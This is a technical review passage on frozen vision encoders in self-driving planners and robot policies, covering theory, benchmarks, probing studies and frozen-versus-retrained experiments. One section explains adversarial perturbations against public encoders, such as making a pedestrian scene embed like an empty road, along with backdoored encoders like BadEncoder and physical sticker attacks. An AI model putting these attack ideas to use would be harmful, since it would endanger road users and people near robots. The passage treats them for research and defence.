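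He then imagines many dashcam pictures with the caption "a black car in front of me". Only some show a pedestrian about to cross, and the traffic light is red in some and green in others. Because the captions match, training pulls the embeddings together, and a planner that works from them can't tell when to stop. Distances, such as the width of the gap beside the parked van, are at similar risk.

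Gal acknowledges that this is too simple. With enough data, some captions of similar scenes will mention the light or the pedestrian, and the encoder has to find a compromise. The mathematics of the loss supports him on this. For an ideal model with unlimited data and capacity, the score between image x and caption t settles at

log [p(t | x) / p(t)],

up to a constant. This measures how much likelier the caption is for that image than for images in general. The ideal scores of two images are identical only if every caption is equally likely for both, so even a few captions that mention the red light are enough to separate them.

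But separating red from green reduces the loss very little. Picking the right caption out of 32,768 takes 15 bits. If one caption in 50 names the colour of the light, and red and green are equally common, then recording the colour provides an average of 0.02 of those bits per image, or about 0.1 percent. An encoder with limited capacity may well use that capacity for other features.

As direct evidence, Gal reports that CLIP did very badly when his group tried it on red and green lights, but he gives no figures and doesn't describe the test. Caption training may not have been the cause. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a width of 58 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so a 30-centimetre lamp is about one pixel across in an image 224 pixels wide. At that distance, much of the colour could be lost before the image reaches the encoder.

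The argument also applies mainly to the whole-image embedding, the only output that CLIP's loss scores. Many VLAs read patch tokens instead, and these may retain the colour of the light or the position of the pedestrian. Harmful invariances can also arise without captions. Parisi and colleagues found one in an encoder trained without text when they added random colour changes. Gal blames how people curate the data, and he limits his criticism to models used as fixed feature extractors, which is the frozen case. If the argument is right, facts that captions mention less often should be harder to read from the embedding, and researchers can test this directly on encoders.

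### Too much invariance

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how much an image can change without affecting a classifier's output. They built a classifier that can also run backwards, from output to image. Its last layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet photo collection, along with many other numbers that the classification doesn't use. They combined the scores from one photo with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a new image. The result looked like the second photo but had exactly the same scores as the first.

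This classifier got 29.5 percent of ImageNet's validation images wrong, close to the 30.4 percent for ResNet18, a widely used network. A similar attack also worked on ResNet152, which can't be run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem largely to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Once a network predicts the label well from a few features, using others does little to reduce the loss. They also trained a classifier to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. The classifier reached 100 percent accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They say more data would not have helped.

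CLIP's loss is also a cross-entropy, with captions in place of categories, so it may have a similar effect. The experiments don't establish this, because they tested the final scores of classifiers trained on labels. In the reversible network, the information missing from those scores was still present in the unused numbers, so a policy with access to the whole layer could have found it. The team also constructed its image pairs deliberately, and a camera on a real road may never record such a pair.

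Efforts to reduce embedding drift can increase this kind of invariance. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training classifiers to withstand small pixel changes made them more likely to overlook changes that alter the right answer. A distant pedestrian 4 pixels wide and 10 pixels tall covers 0.08 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel frame, so an encoder that has learned to ignore every change of that size will also ignore the pedestrian.

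### How errors grow in a closed loop

When a car is moving, a wrong action also changes the next image. This matters most for policies that learn by imitation, from recordings of an expert's views and actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a worst-case bound for such policies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

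J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

J is the expected total cost over T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The learned policy is π and the expert is π*. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, J(π) can exceed J(π*) by as much as 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the difference would be at most Tε = 0.1.

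In the worst case, all the errors fall at the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10 percent chance of a mistake at the first step and none after that on the expert's route. If that mistake takes the car into views missing from the training data, the policy may go wrong at all 100 steps, which gives an expected 0.1 × 100 = 10 mistakes. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the expected number is about 5.

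The cost can't exceed 1 per step, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound over T steps as the smaller of T and T²ε. With ε = 0.001, the two are equal at 1,000 steps, or about 56 seconds of driving if each step is one run of Tesla's encoder, which runs 18 times a second. For longer drives the bound is T, which is the most the cost could be anyway.

Encoder errors can easily cluster in this way. If glare hides a pedestrian for two seconds, an encoder running at 18 frames per second can make the same error 36 times in a row. The car's approach can also end the error, because the pedestrian grows in the image and the embedding may become distinguishable from that of an empty road. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop under firm braking, so this change may come in time at 20 metres but is too late at 10.

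The bound is smaller if the expert could always recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that any single mistake would add to the total cost if the expert took over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the policy itself gets into. With the same ε and T, and u = 3, this is 0.3. They proposed DAgger to reduce that ε. The policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for every situation that arises, and the policy retrains on all the data so far. But DAgger can't separate scenes that share an embedding. The expert would label the same embedding "brake" in one case and "drive on" in another, and the policy would tend to learn the more common label.

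*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the shortfall of a policy trained to imitate an expert can grow only linearly with the number of steps, rather than with the square of that number, and doesn't grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. The result applies to policies that use the same weights at every step and train with a logarithmic loss, and to experts who always act the same way in the same situation. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the shortfall. The guarantee requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy. That requirement fails when the encoder merges scenes, because a human driver brakes for a pedestrian who is missing from the embedding, and no policy that reads only the embedding can do the same.

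Continuous actions, such as steering and braking, can also make errors worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some problems with such actions, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations don't help.

### How often scenes merge

None of these results shows how often merged scenes occur on real roads or in real workshops. The 1-in-1,000 figure for the pedestrian and every value of d were assumptions.

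Experiments can bound d from below much more easily than from above. If a classifier trained on embeddings tells two equally common scene types apart with 10 percent error, then (1 − d)/2 is at most 0.1, so d is at least 0.8 and the encoder must have kept information that separates them. If the classifier does no better than chance, d could still be close to 1, since another classifier might succeed. Failure therefore only suggests that the encoder lost the information, though the evidence is stronger if capable classifiers trained on plenty of data also fail.

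Rare scenes are even harder to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that merging affects fewer than one frame in a million, testers would need about 3 million independent frames with no cases of merging. They would also need a way to recognise a case without relying on the encoder.

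## Tests of encoders on their own

Researchers can test an encoder without a policy attached to see what information it loses. Such tests require few resources and can isolate a single fact, such as which way a pedestrian is facing. But one method may find a fact in an embedding that another method missed, and the best-known test of this kind led to a dispute over that point.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

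Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for erroneous agreement in CLIP. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They searched two large photo collections for pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, the encoder trained without text, and called these CLIP-blind pairs. If DINOv2 separates two photos and CLIP doesn't, CLIP has probably failed to encode a visible difference.

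The MMVP benchmark has 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, for example whether a dog faces left or right. A VLM gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25 percent. Human volunteers got 95.7 percent of the individual questions right. Of the VLMs tested in late 2023, only OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with a CLIP encoder, scored 24.7 percent.

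A second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests CLIP-type models directly. It has 135 pairs of images in nine categories, and the model has to match the two images in each pair to their descriptions. OpenAI's large CLIP model got 19.3 percent of the pairs right, SigLIP 37.8 percent and the best model 39.3 percent. Model size helped little, since a model with 5 billion weights scored 33.3 percent. Larger images didn't help either, as SigLIP went from 37.8 percent with 224-pixel images to 37.0 percent with 384-pixel images. None of the ten models matched more than 4 of the 15 pairs that differed in orientation. One pair is worth 6.67 points in a category this small, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single category scores, but low scores from all ten models are harder to dismiss.

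Tong and colleagues argued that VLMs inherit these weaknesses. Across the nine categories, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another VLM with a CLIP encoder, correlated above 0.7 with CLIP's own scores. That fits their explanation, but nine categories is a small sample, and some kinds of question may be harder for every model.

The team got more direct evidence by changing the encoder's output. When they replaced three-quarters of the CLIP features in the original LLaVA with DINOv2 features, LLaVA's MMVP score rose from 5.5 to 18.7 percent, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Giving the language model alternating tokens from the two encoders raised the MMVP score to 16.7 percent without that loss. In the newer LLaVA-1.5, alternating the tokens added only 3.3 points. OpenVLA similarly pairs SigLIP with DINOv2.

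The search method doesn't measure how common such pairs are, because the team was looking for failures. It also can't find differences that CLIP and DINOv2 both miss.

The scores from 2023 are out of date for VLMs, but not for the original CLIP, whose weights haven't changed. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* gives two of OpenAI's CLIP models 12.6 and 17.8 percent on the matching test. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), two newly trained multimodal models score 51.3 and 63.0 percent on MMVP. Those scores would be a big advance if they count pairs, but the lower one would be close to guessing if they count single questions. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a different test of visual detail, includes more recent commercial models. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 12.6 percent overall, compared with 55.2 for GPT-5.5 and 69.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Current models are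 clearly much better at detail, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain comes from better encoders.

### The same encoder with a better reader

Li, Koh and Du disputed the diagnosis in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024). They used What'sUp, a set of 820 photos of household objects in controlled arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. According to an earlier version of their paper, *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, the CLIP embeddings of the left and right photos had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. By Tong and colleagues' measure, CLIP should be unable to tell such photos apart.

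CLIP chose the right caption for 49.0 percent of the photos and got both photos in a pair right only 1.9 percent of the time, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. These figures imply that it chose the same caption for both photos in about 94 percent of pairs, which is expected when two embeddings nearly coincide.

LLaVA-1.5 uses the same encoder as CLIP, with the same frozen weights. It got 93.2 percent of the pairs right when Li and colleagues scored it by the probability it gave to "yes", and 98.1 percent when it answered in words. The encoder had therefore kept the information needed to tell left from right, but CLIP's method of comparing images with captions had failed to use it.

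Part of the explanation is that LLaVA-1.5 receives all 576 patch tokens, while CLIP compares captions with a single vector derived from the class token. Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the class token. It answered 8.7 percent of the left–right pairs correctly, while a version they trained the same way with patch tokens answered 68.9 percent correctly.

Results also depend on the question in the prompt. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that, like CLIP, reduces an image to one vector and compares it with captions. The model matched 95.1 percent of the pairs when the prompt included a question about left and right, and none when it didn't. They attribute this to the question giving more weight to the relevant patches.

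CLIP still matched only 1.0 percent of the pairs after further training on LLaVA-1.5's data, including false captions with "left" and "right" swapped. Its encoder stayed frozen in that experiment, but retraining SigLIP's encoder in the same way didn't help either. CLIP also stayed below chance with a stronger text encoder.

### What remains of the original claim

Even a cosine similarity above 0.99 doesn't prove that an encoder has lost the difference between two images. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.99 are still 0.14 apart, which can be enough for a trained policy to tell the images apart if little else moves the embedding in that direction. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) examined a related theory, that caption training leaves the distances between images poorly calibrated, and also found that the distribution of cosine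 similarities is not a reliable sign of the supposed fault.

A poor match between an image and a caption is also weak evidence that the encoder has lost information. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that an image's embedding moves away from the label of any one object as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, random noise is about as close to those labels as the real image is. A busy junction easily contains that many. But Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings to detect one odd object, such as a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The classifiers were right more than 80 percent of the time with up to 35 objects. The task depends on which colour belongs to which shape, so the embeddings must contain that information, even though CLIP often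 gets it wrong when it matches images to captions.

The objection to single-vector embeddings still partly holds. A language model trained on CLIP's class token alone did no better than chance at telling left from right. A robot policy or runtime monitor that uses only that vector may have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues' robot policies used only a class token, though from a different encoder.

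Some of the MMVP failures also remain when the encoder is part of a VLM. Li and colleagues tested three VLMs with the same frozen CLIP encoder, and the best got 50.0 percent of the MMVP pairs right, compared with 14.0 percent for CLIP itself. The remaining errors don't necessarily come from the encoder. Generating answers with a method that gives the image more influence raised LLaVA-1.5's score by about 6 points, as much as adding a second encoder did. In the earlier version of the paper, accuracy also rose when the model was given both images at once.

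LLaVA-1.5's success may not carry over to driving, because the question specified what the model should look for. A driving planner usually gets a route, which doesn't mention the pedestrians it will encounter. Similarly, a robot instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" names two relevant objects but not a hand that enters the workspace.

### Facts in simulated traffic

Household objects and internet photos differ from traffic, and two natural photos usually differ from each other in more than one way. To avoid both problems, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made the images for *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* in CARLA, a driving simulator. Within each set, the images are identical except for one fact, such as whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel is present, or whether a truck ahead has its left or right blinker on.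 The team repeated each set with the object 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres away and made 500 images for each answer (such as "left" or "right") at each distance.

The study tested five VLMs with fewer than 4 billion weights, because larger ones don't run on typical vehicle computers. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general models, VST (tested in two versions) was trained for spatial reasoning, and DriveFusionQA was fine-tuned for driving. The encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL come from the SigLIP 2 family. All the encoders were tested as they are in the finished VLMs, and the VLMs' builders may have retrained these encoders.

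The team trained linear probes on the output of every layer, from the start of the vision encoder to the end of the language model. For most facts, they trained the probes on images of eight simulated towns and tested them on images of another. They averaged the patch tokens because storing them all would have taken too much space. Averaging tends to hide facts about left and right, so for those they also averaged each side of the image separately and gave the probe both results.

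The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, among the six models at the shortest distance, which is 10 metres for the side of the road and 5 metres for everything else. The encoder column uses the plain average of the patch tokens.

| Fact | Guessing | Probe, end of vision encoder | Probe, end of language model | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50 | 93–100 | 95–100 | 87–100 |
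| Barrel present | 50 | 94–99 | 100 | 82–100 |
| Number of pedestrians (0–4) | 20 | 61–74 | 82–89 | 76–87 |
| Number of barrels (0–4) | 20 | 74–95 | 96–98 | 74–91 |
| Which truck blinker is on | 50 | 53–58 | 89–100 | 50–100 |
| Side of the road a pedestrian is on | 50 | 63–74 | 98–100 | 63–100 |
| Direction a pedestrian is walking | 50 | 56–71 | 61–67 | 45–53 |
| Direction a bicycle is moving | 50 | 70–86 | 75–87 | 38–50 |

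All the encoders clearly represent whether a nearby pedestrian or barrel is present. How many there are is harder to read, especially for pedestrians, because they can overlap, while the barrels stand in a neat row. The count becomes clearer in the middle layers of the language model, presumably because the model has processed the question by then.

The probe on the vision encoder did little better than guessing on the blinker, partly because the left and right sides were averaged together. With the two sides averaged separately, the probes reached roughly 92 percent for Ovis2.5 and 87 percent for Qwen3-VL at 5 metres. The encoder's output still contained the position of the light, which the language model used to identify the active blinker. From 20 metres onwards, the output contained too little of this information for the language model to do so.

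The probes did worst at detecting which way a pedestrian was walking, which bears directly on whether that person is about to enter the lane. They could not detect it well from the averaged tokens in any layer of any model. When the two sides were averaged separately, some of the information was detectable at 5 metres in the middle layers of Ovis2.5's and Qwen3-VL's encoders, but it faded in later layers. The direction of bicycles was easier to detect up close, perhaps because bicycles are larger, but at 20 metres or more the probes did barely better than chance.

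Distance made almost every fact harder for the probes to read. They detected a pedestrian nearly perfectly from 5 to 20 metres and less well from 30 to 50. This gap arose in the vision encoder, and the language model made up for only part of it. At 30 metres, the pedestrian covers 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920-by-1080 image. If a system shrinks the frame to a width of 224 pixels, the same person would be about 6 pixels wide, less than half the width of one 16-pixel patch. A car at 50 km/h covers those 30 metres in just over two seconds. Theodoridis and colleagues add that nobody should expect an encoder to represent a person equally well at 5 and at 50 metres.

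Specialised training made little difference. The VST models and DriveFusionQA had broadly the same strengths and gaps as the general models.

A probe can succeed by picking up an accidental feature of the simulator, so the team tested the probes for pedestrian presence and number on real photos from nuScenes, a driving dataset. Depending on the model, the probes were right about presence in 82 to 98 percent of 168 photos, and about number in 62 to 90 percent of 52 photos. The team also added or subtracted a probe's learned direction in the language model's activations. In at least 94 percent of usable cases, this removed a pedestrian from the model's description of the scene while the rest of the description stayed accurate. The models therefore use these directions when they answer. The same intervention failed for orientation, as expected from the probes' poor results on it.

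### When the information is present and the answer is wrong

In many cases, the probes did better than the models themselves. At 5 metres, InternVL3.5 answered the blinker question correctly 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while a probe on its last layer was right 99.9 percent of the time. DriveFusionQA, the model fine-tuned for driving, named the correct side of the road for 63 percent of pedestrians, while its probe was right for 99 percent.

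In Theodoridis and colleagues' terms, these are cognitive failures. The models' wrong answers about which way a pedestrian was walking are perceptual failures, because the probes on the last layer also did little better than guessing. Better training of the link between images and words is more likely to help with InternVL3.5's blinker problem than a better vision encoder.

The team found one partial cause of cognitive failures. A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, and several of them can express the same answer. If the correct answer's probability is split between "zero" and variants of "none", a wrong answer can become the most likely token. This explained some of the gaps but not others.

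A "perceptual failure" can occur even when the vision encoder has captured the needed information, because the team's test uses the last layer of the whole model, and information can be lost before that layer. At 5 and 10 metres, Ovis2.5's encoder kept enough of the image's layout for a probe to identify which way a bicycle was moving, but the language model didn't turn this into a correct answer. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck for orientation is the language model at short range and the vision encoder at long range.

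A linear probe can also miss nonlinear information, as discussed in the section on theory. This limit matters more in the early layers than at the last one. After the last layer, only one linear step remains before the model outputs a word, so information that isn't linear by then can't affect the answer.

That argument applies to models that answer in words. In a VLA with a separate action expert, a nonlinear network reads the embeddings, sometimes from earlier layers, so it may extract information that the probes missed. It may also read patch tokens individually, which avoids the information loss from averaging. The probe results are therefore a pessimistic estimate of what an action expert could learn. Whether it does learn this information depends on its training data.

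The tests were also small, with 50 images per answer at each distance. Allowing for chance, the true accuracies could be about 8 points lower on average than the measured ones, though the team found that the overall pattern still held. Larger VLMs may behave differently. The team did not check the blinker and orientation results on real photos.

### Road images with added damage

*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) measured how far embeddings drift when the image is damaged but the scene stays the same, whereas the CARLA tests used clear images and changed one fact about the scene. The study applied seven kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to 2,000 road images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset.

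To turn embeddings into decisions, he used frozen CLIP encoders for images and text. He wrote six phrases for hazards, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and five for safe scenes, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score of an image x is

Λ(x) = max over hazard phrases of f(x)·g(h) − max over safe phrases of f(x)·g(n),

where f(x) is the image's embedding, and g(h) and g(n) are the embeddings of a hazard phrase and a safe phrase, all of length 1. A positive score means that the image is closer to its best hazard phrase than to its best safe phrase. Richards then measured how far each kind of damage moved the embedding, how much it changed the score, and how often the score changed sign.

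The next table gives the correlation between the movement of the embedding and the change in the score. Its other columns are percentages of all image tests with that kind of damage.

| Damage | Correlation | Verdict changed | Hazard became safe | Safe became hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
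| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2 | 20.1 | 4.2 |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Blocked areas | 0.27 | 17.8 | 2.5 | 15.3 |

Embedding drift does not reliably predict changed decisions, since the correlations between the two are not all close to 1. It is a fair guide for JPEG compression, which moves embeddings a lot but changes relatively few decisions, and a poor one for blocked areas. Motion blur changed the most decisions. Richards found that many of the changes under motion blur and in partly blocked images came with only small movements of the embedding.

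An embedding can drift without changing the decision because, as long as the same two phrases remain the best matches, the score depends only on the embedding's position along one line, the difference between those phrases' embeddings. Movement at right angles to that line doesn't affect the score, but a small movement along it can change the decision if the score was already near zero. The score can change by at most L times the distance the embedding moves, where L is the distance between the two phrases' embeddings. Richards estimated L at 0.70 to 1.10. In his data the score never changed by more than about 0.05 to 0.07 times the movement, so most of the drift was in directions that don't affect the score.

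The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Five of the seven kinds of damage mainly caused hazards to be classified as safe, which for a car means failing to brake. Fog caused about as many errors in one direction as in the other. Blocking part of the image mainly caused safe scenes to be classified as hazards, perhaps because a large blank patch looks more like an obstacle than a clear lane. Richards' masks covered 5 to 60 percent of the image. A car that has lost more than half its view should slow down anyway, so some of these false alarms would lead to the right action.

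The percentages measure how often CLIP's classification changed, not how often it missed a hazard. Richards compared CLIP's classification of each damaged image with its classification of the clean version, and nobody had labelled which scenes were dangerous. If CLIP wrongly classifies a quiet street as hazardous and blur reverses that, the table counts the correction as a hazard that became safe. The balance between the last two columns also depends on how many clean images scored on each side of zero.

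The score compares one vector with eleven phrases, a way of reading the encoder's output that Li and colleagues showed to be weak. A planner trained on patch tokens might handle blur better, or it might handle it worse, because training could make it sensitive to directions in feature space that the phrases don't capture.

### Attacks on published encoders

Blur and fog arise by accident, but an attacker can search for the image changes that do the most harm. To attack a planner, an attacker normally needs a copy of it or a great many trials. The attack is much easier if the builder used a published encoder and left its weights unchanged, because the attacker can download the same encoder, try out changes to an image and see exactly how each one moves the embedding.

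The attacker then looks for a change δ, too small for people to notice, that makes f(x + δ) very different from f(x). This search doesn't involve the policy, so the attacker can prepare δ without knowing which system will use the embeddings. Researchers therefore call such a change a downstream-agnostic perturbation. One perturbation could affect every policy that shares the encoder.

Changing an image's embedding may not change the policy's action, as Richards' results for JPEG compression suggest, and an attacker without access to the policy doesn't know which changes to the embedding affect the action. A more dangerous attack would make one scene's embedding match another's, for example by altering an image of a road with a pedestrian so that its embedding matches that of an empty road.

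Retraining the encoder makes the attacker's copy less accurate, which may weaken the attack. This protects a system only if the retrained weights stay private. OpenVLA's encoders were retrained, but the whole model is public, so an attacker can use the exact weights. With a closed product, the attacker would first have to find out or guess which encoder it uses.

A second threat is that someone alters an encoder before others download it. The altered encoder works normally until a chosen pattern appears in the image, then produces an embedding of the attacker's choice. BadEncoder is an attack of this kind. Policies trained on such an encoder can inherit the hidden behaviour, and freezing the encoder preserves it. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal it, because the test images don't contain the pattern. Builders can check that their copy matches the developer's release, but this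 doesn't help if that release was already compromised.

Defenders can make an encoder resist small perturbations by retraining it to give an image nearly the same embedding before and after an attack, as Robust CLIP does. If clean images also keep roughly their old embeddings, existing policies can use the new encoder with little or no retraining of their own. However, the encoder may also give nearly the same embedding to images that differ in important ways, since Jacobsen reported similar excessive invariance in classifiers trained to withstand small changes. It therefore needs a test for this erroneous agreement as well as a test against attacks.

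An attacker on the street has to place a physical object, such as a sticker or a poster, in the camera's view, because they can't edit its pixels directly. The object has to work from changing distances and angles, in varying light, and after the software has shrunk the frame. At 30 metres, the traffic barrel in the CARLA images covers only 34 by 43 pixels, which leaves little room for a fine pattern. A robot arm at a workbench is probably an easier target, because its cameras are close to the objects and the lighting is steady. How often such an object would cause a crash or a failed grasp depends on the policy, so tests of the encoder alone can't measure it.

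### From embeddings to actions

None of these tests directly measures how an encoder affects driving or grasping. An encoder can lose information that the policy doesn't need. For example, if a car is already slowing for a red light, it doesn't matter whether its encoder can tell which blinker is on in a truck 40 metres ahead. The policy can also fail to learn to use information that the encoder keeps, as with the blinkers that InternVL3.5 recorded and then got wrong.

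The tests also use image sets whose proportions differ from those on real roads. In the CARLA sets, half of the images for the presence test contain a pedestrian. If a probe is right 95 percent of the time on such a set, most of its alarms could still be false on a road where only one frame in 1,000 contains a pedestrian. If its 5 percent error rate applied equally to frames with and without pedestrians, then in 100,000 frames it would detect 95 of the 100 with a pedestrian and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

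Each image is also a separate trial, so these tests leave out the closed-loop effects described earlier. Motion blur, which changed the most verdicts in Richards' test, depends on the speed of the car and the objects around it, so the policy's actions affect how often it occurs. Recorded images can't reproduce this effect.

Researchers can't convert an encoder's score on tests of the encoder alone into a number of missed stops or failed grasps. To measure the encoder's effect on actions, they have to attach a policy and change only the encoder, or only its training.

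## Experiments that compare frozen with retrained encoders

Two 2026 studies each trained a policy with a pretrained encoder frozen and again with it retrained, and reached opposite conclusions. *FROST-Drive*, by Dong, Zhu and colleagues, got slightly better driving plans from the frozen encoder. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, freezing the encoder lowered a simulated robot arm's success rate by about 20 percentage points. Most other robot experiments also favour retraining.

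### A driving planner with a frozen encoder

Dong and colleagues took encoders from InternVL3, a family of open VLMs. The encoder turns each of five camera images into 256 tokens, and a trainable adapter condenses the resulting 1,280 tokens into 256. The planner combines the condensed tokens with a command (left, straight or right) and the car's motion over the past four seconds, and outputs 20 waypoints for the next five seconds. The data come from Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, which has 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each. Waymo chose scenes with events that make up less than 0.003 percent of daily driving, such as a fallen pedestrian or an obstacle on a freeway.

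The main metric, the Rater Feedback Score, compares the planned position with a reference path after 3 and 5 seconds. The sideways and lengthwise errors are each divided by a tolerance, and Δ is the larger of the two results. If Δ is at most 1, the plan gets the full score r of the reference path. Otherwise it gets

r × 0.1^(Δ − 1).

At 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances after 5 seconds are 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. Below 1.4 metres per second, they are half that. A car in the faster range that is 2.7 metres to the side of the reference after 5 seconds has a Δ of 1.5 and, with r = 10, scores 3.2.

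Dong and colleagues compared the encoders without using human ratings, despite the metric's name. For the validation scenes, they used the path the car actually drove as the reference and set r to 10. The metric is also lenient about stopping distance. If the recorded car is standing still after 5 seconds, a plan that puts it 3.5 metres further on still gets full marks for that moment, even if that position is on a pedestrian crossing.

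| Encoder | Treatment on driving data | Rater Feedback Score | Average error over 3 s (m) | Average error over 5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Frozen | 7.39 | 2.28 | 3.08 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 7.79 | 1.20 | 2.15 |
| InternVL3-1B | Frozen | 8.09 | 1.84 | 2.42 |
| InternVL3-14B | Frozen | 8.17 | 1.04 | 1.88 |
| InternVL3-14B | Retrained | 8.13 | 1.47 | 2.19 |
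| InternVL3-38B | Frozen | 8.17 | 0.98 | 1.83 |
| InternVL3-78B | Frozen | 8.24 | 0.95 | 1.74 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise that every frozen VLM encoder scored higher than the retrained vision transformer, but these models differ in pretraining as well as in freezing. Only the two InternVL3-14B results isolate the effect of freezing, and their scores differ by 0.04 on a ten-point scale. The paper gives a margin of about 0.015 for each score. If these margins are standard errors, the difference is about twice its standard error, so its statistical significance is borderline.

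The frozen version's lead is clearer in average distance from the recorded path over five seconds, which was 1.88 metres against 2.19 for the retrained version. However, Dong and colleagues don't report the learning rate or length of training for the retrained version, so poor settings could explain why it did worse. Retraining apparently helped the plain vision transformer, which scored 7.79 retrained and 7.39 frozen. The results support a narrower claim than the paper makes, that retraining a good VLM encoder on this dataset brought no benefit.

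The team's best model also came third on Waymo's public leaderboard, with 7.86 points against 8.04 for the leader. Leaderboard entries differ in many ways besides freezing, so this ranking doesn't show whether freezing helped.

### A small robot policy with DINOv2

The robot study used a policy with 48.9 million weights, 22 million of them in a small DINOv2 encoder. The policy condenses each camera's 256 patch tokens into 48 and predicts the arm's next 12 actions. The team tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with 50 trials on each of 40 tasks.

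| Encoder | Starting weights | Treatment on robot data | Success (%) | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | Retrained | 97.0 | 0.81 |
| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | Frozen | 77.2 | 0.24 |
| Vision transformer | Random | Trained from scratch | 78.1 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | Retrained | 74.5 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-34 | Random | Trained from scratch | 82.1 | 0.54 |

The first two rows are directly comparable because their policies differ only in whether the encoder was trained. With 2,000 trials per policy, chance in the trials can shift a success rate by about 2 points. The 20-point loss from freezing is far too large to be explained by that variation, while the frozen encoder and the transformer trained from scratch are effectively tied. The study is limited because the team used a single random seed for training and tested freezing only on LIBERO.

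The last column comes from a probe for action-relevant detail. After training each policy, the team fixed everything up to the 48 tokens per camera and trained a small network to predict the next actions from them. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared distance of the actions from their mean).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average action scores 0. The score dropped from 0.81 to 0.24, so the team concludes that frozen features retain much less of the detail needed for action.

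The drop probably overstates the difference between the encoders. The probe's test episodes were new to the probe, but the policy had trained on the full dataset, so the retrained encoder had already learned from those episodes, while the frozen one hadn't. The probe also uses the tokens after the policy has condensed them, so DINOv2's output may have contained some of the missing detail before that step removed it.

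R² does not reliably predict success either. The frozen encoder and the transformer trained from scratch succeed about equally often, although their R² values are 0.24 and 0.59, respectively. The ImageNet ResNet has the second-highest R² but the lowest success rate.

### Other robot experiments

Interest in frozen encoders for control grew in 2022 with papers by Parisi and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, who used masked pretraining. Parisi and colleagues' frozen encoders beat training from scratch on small datasets, but that result doesn't show whether a pretrained encoder should stay frozen.

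*Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 200 demonstrations per task. It paired four frozen encoders with four kinds of policy on four simulated tasks, and reported an average gap of 42 percent in favour of training everything from scratch. The gap varied widely between encoders. On a scale from 0 to 1, training from scratch averaged 0.86, a frozen ImageNet encoder 0.64, and VIP, an encoder trained on videos of human activity, about 0.15. The ImageNet encoder trailed training from scratch by 0.04 at picking up a can, but by 0.38 at pushing a T-shaped block into position.

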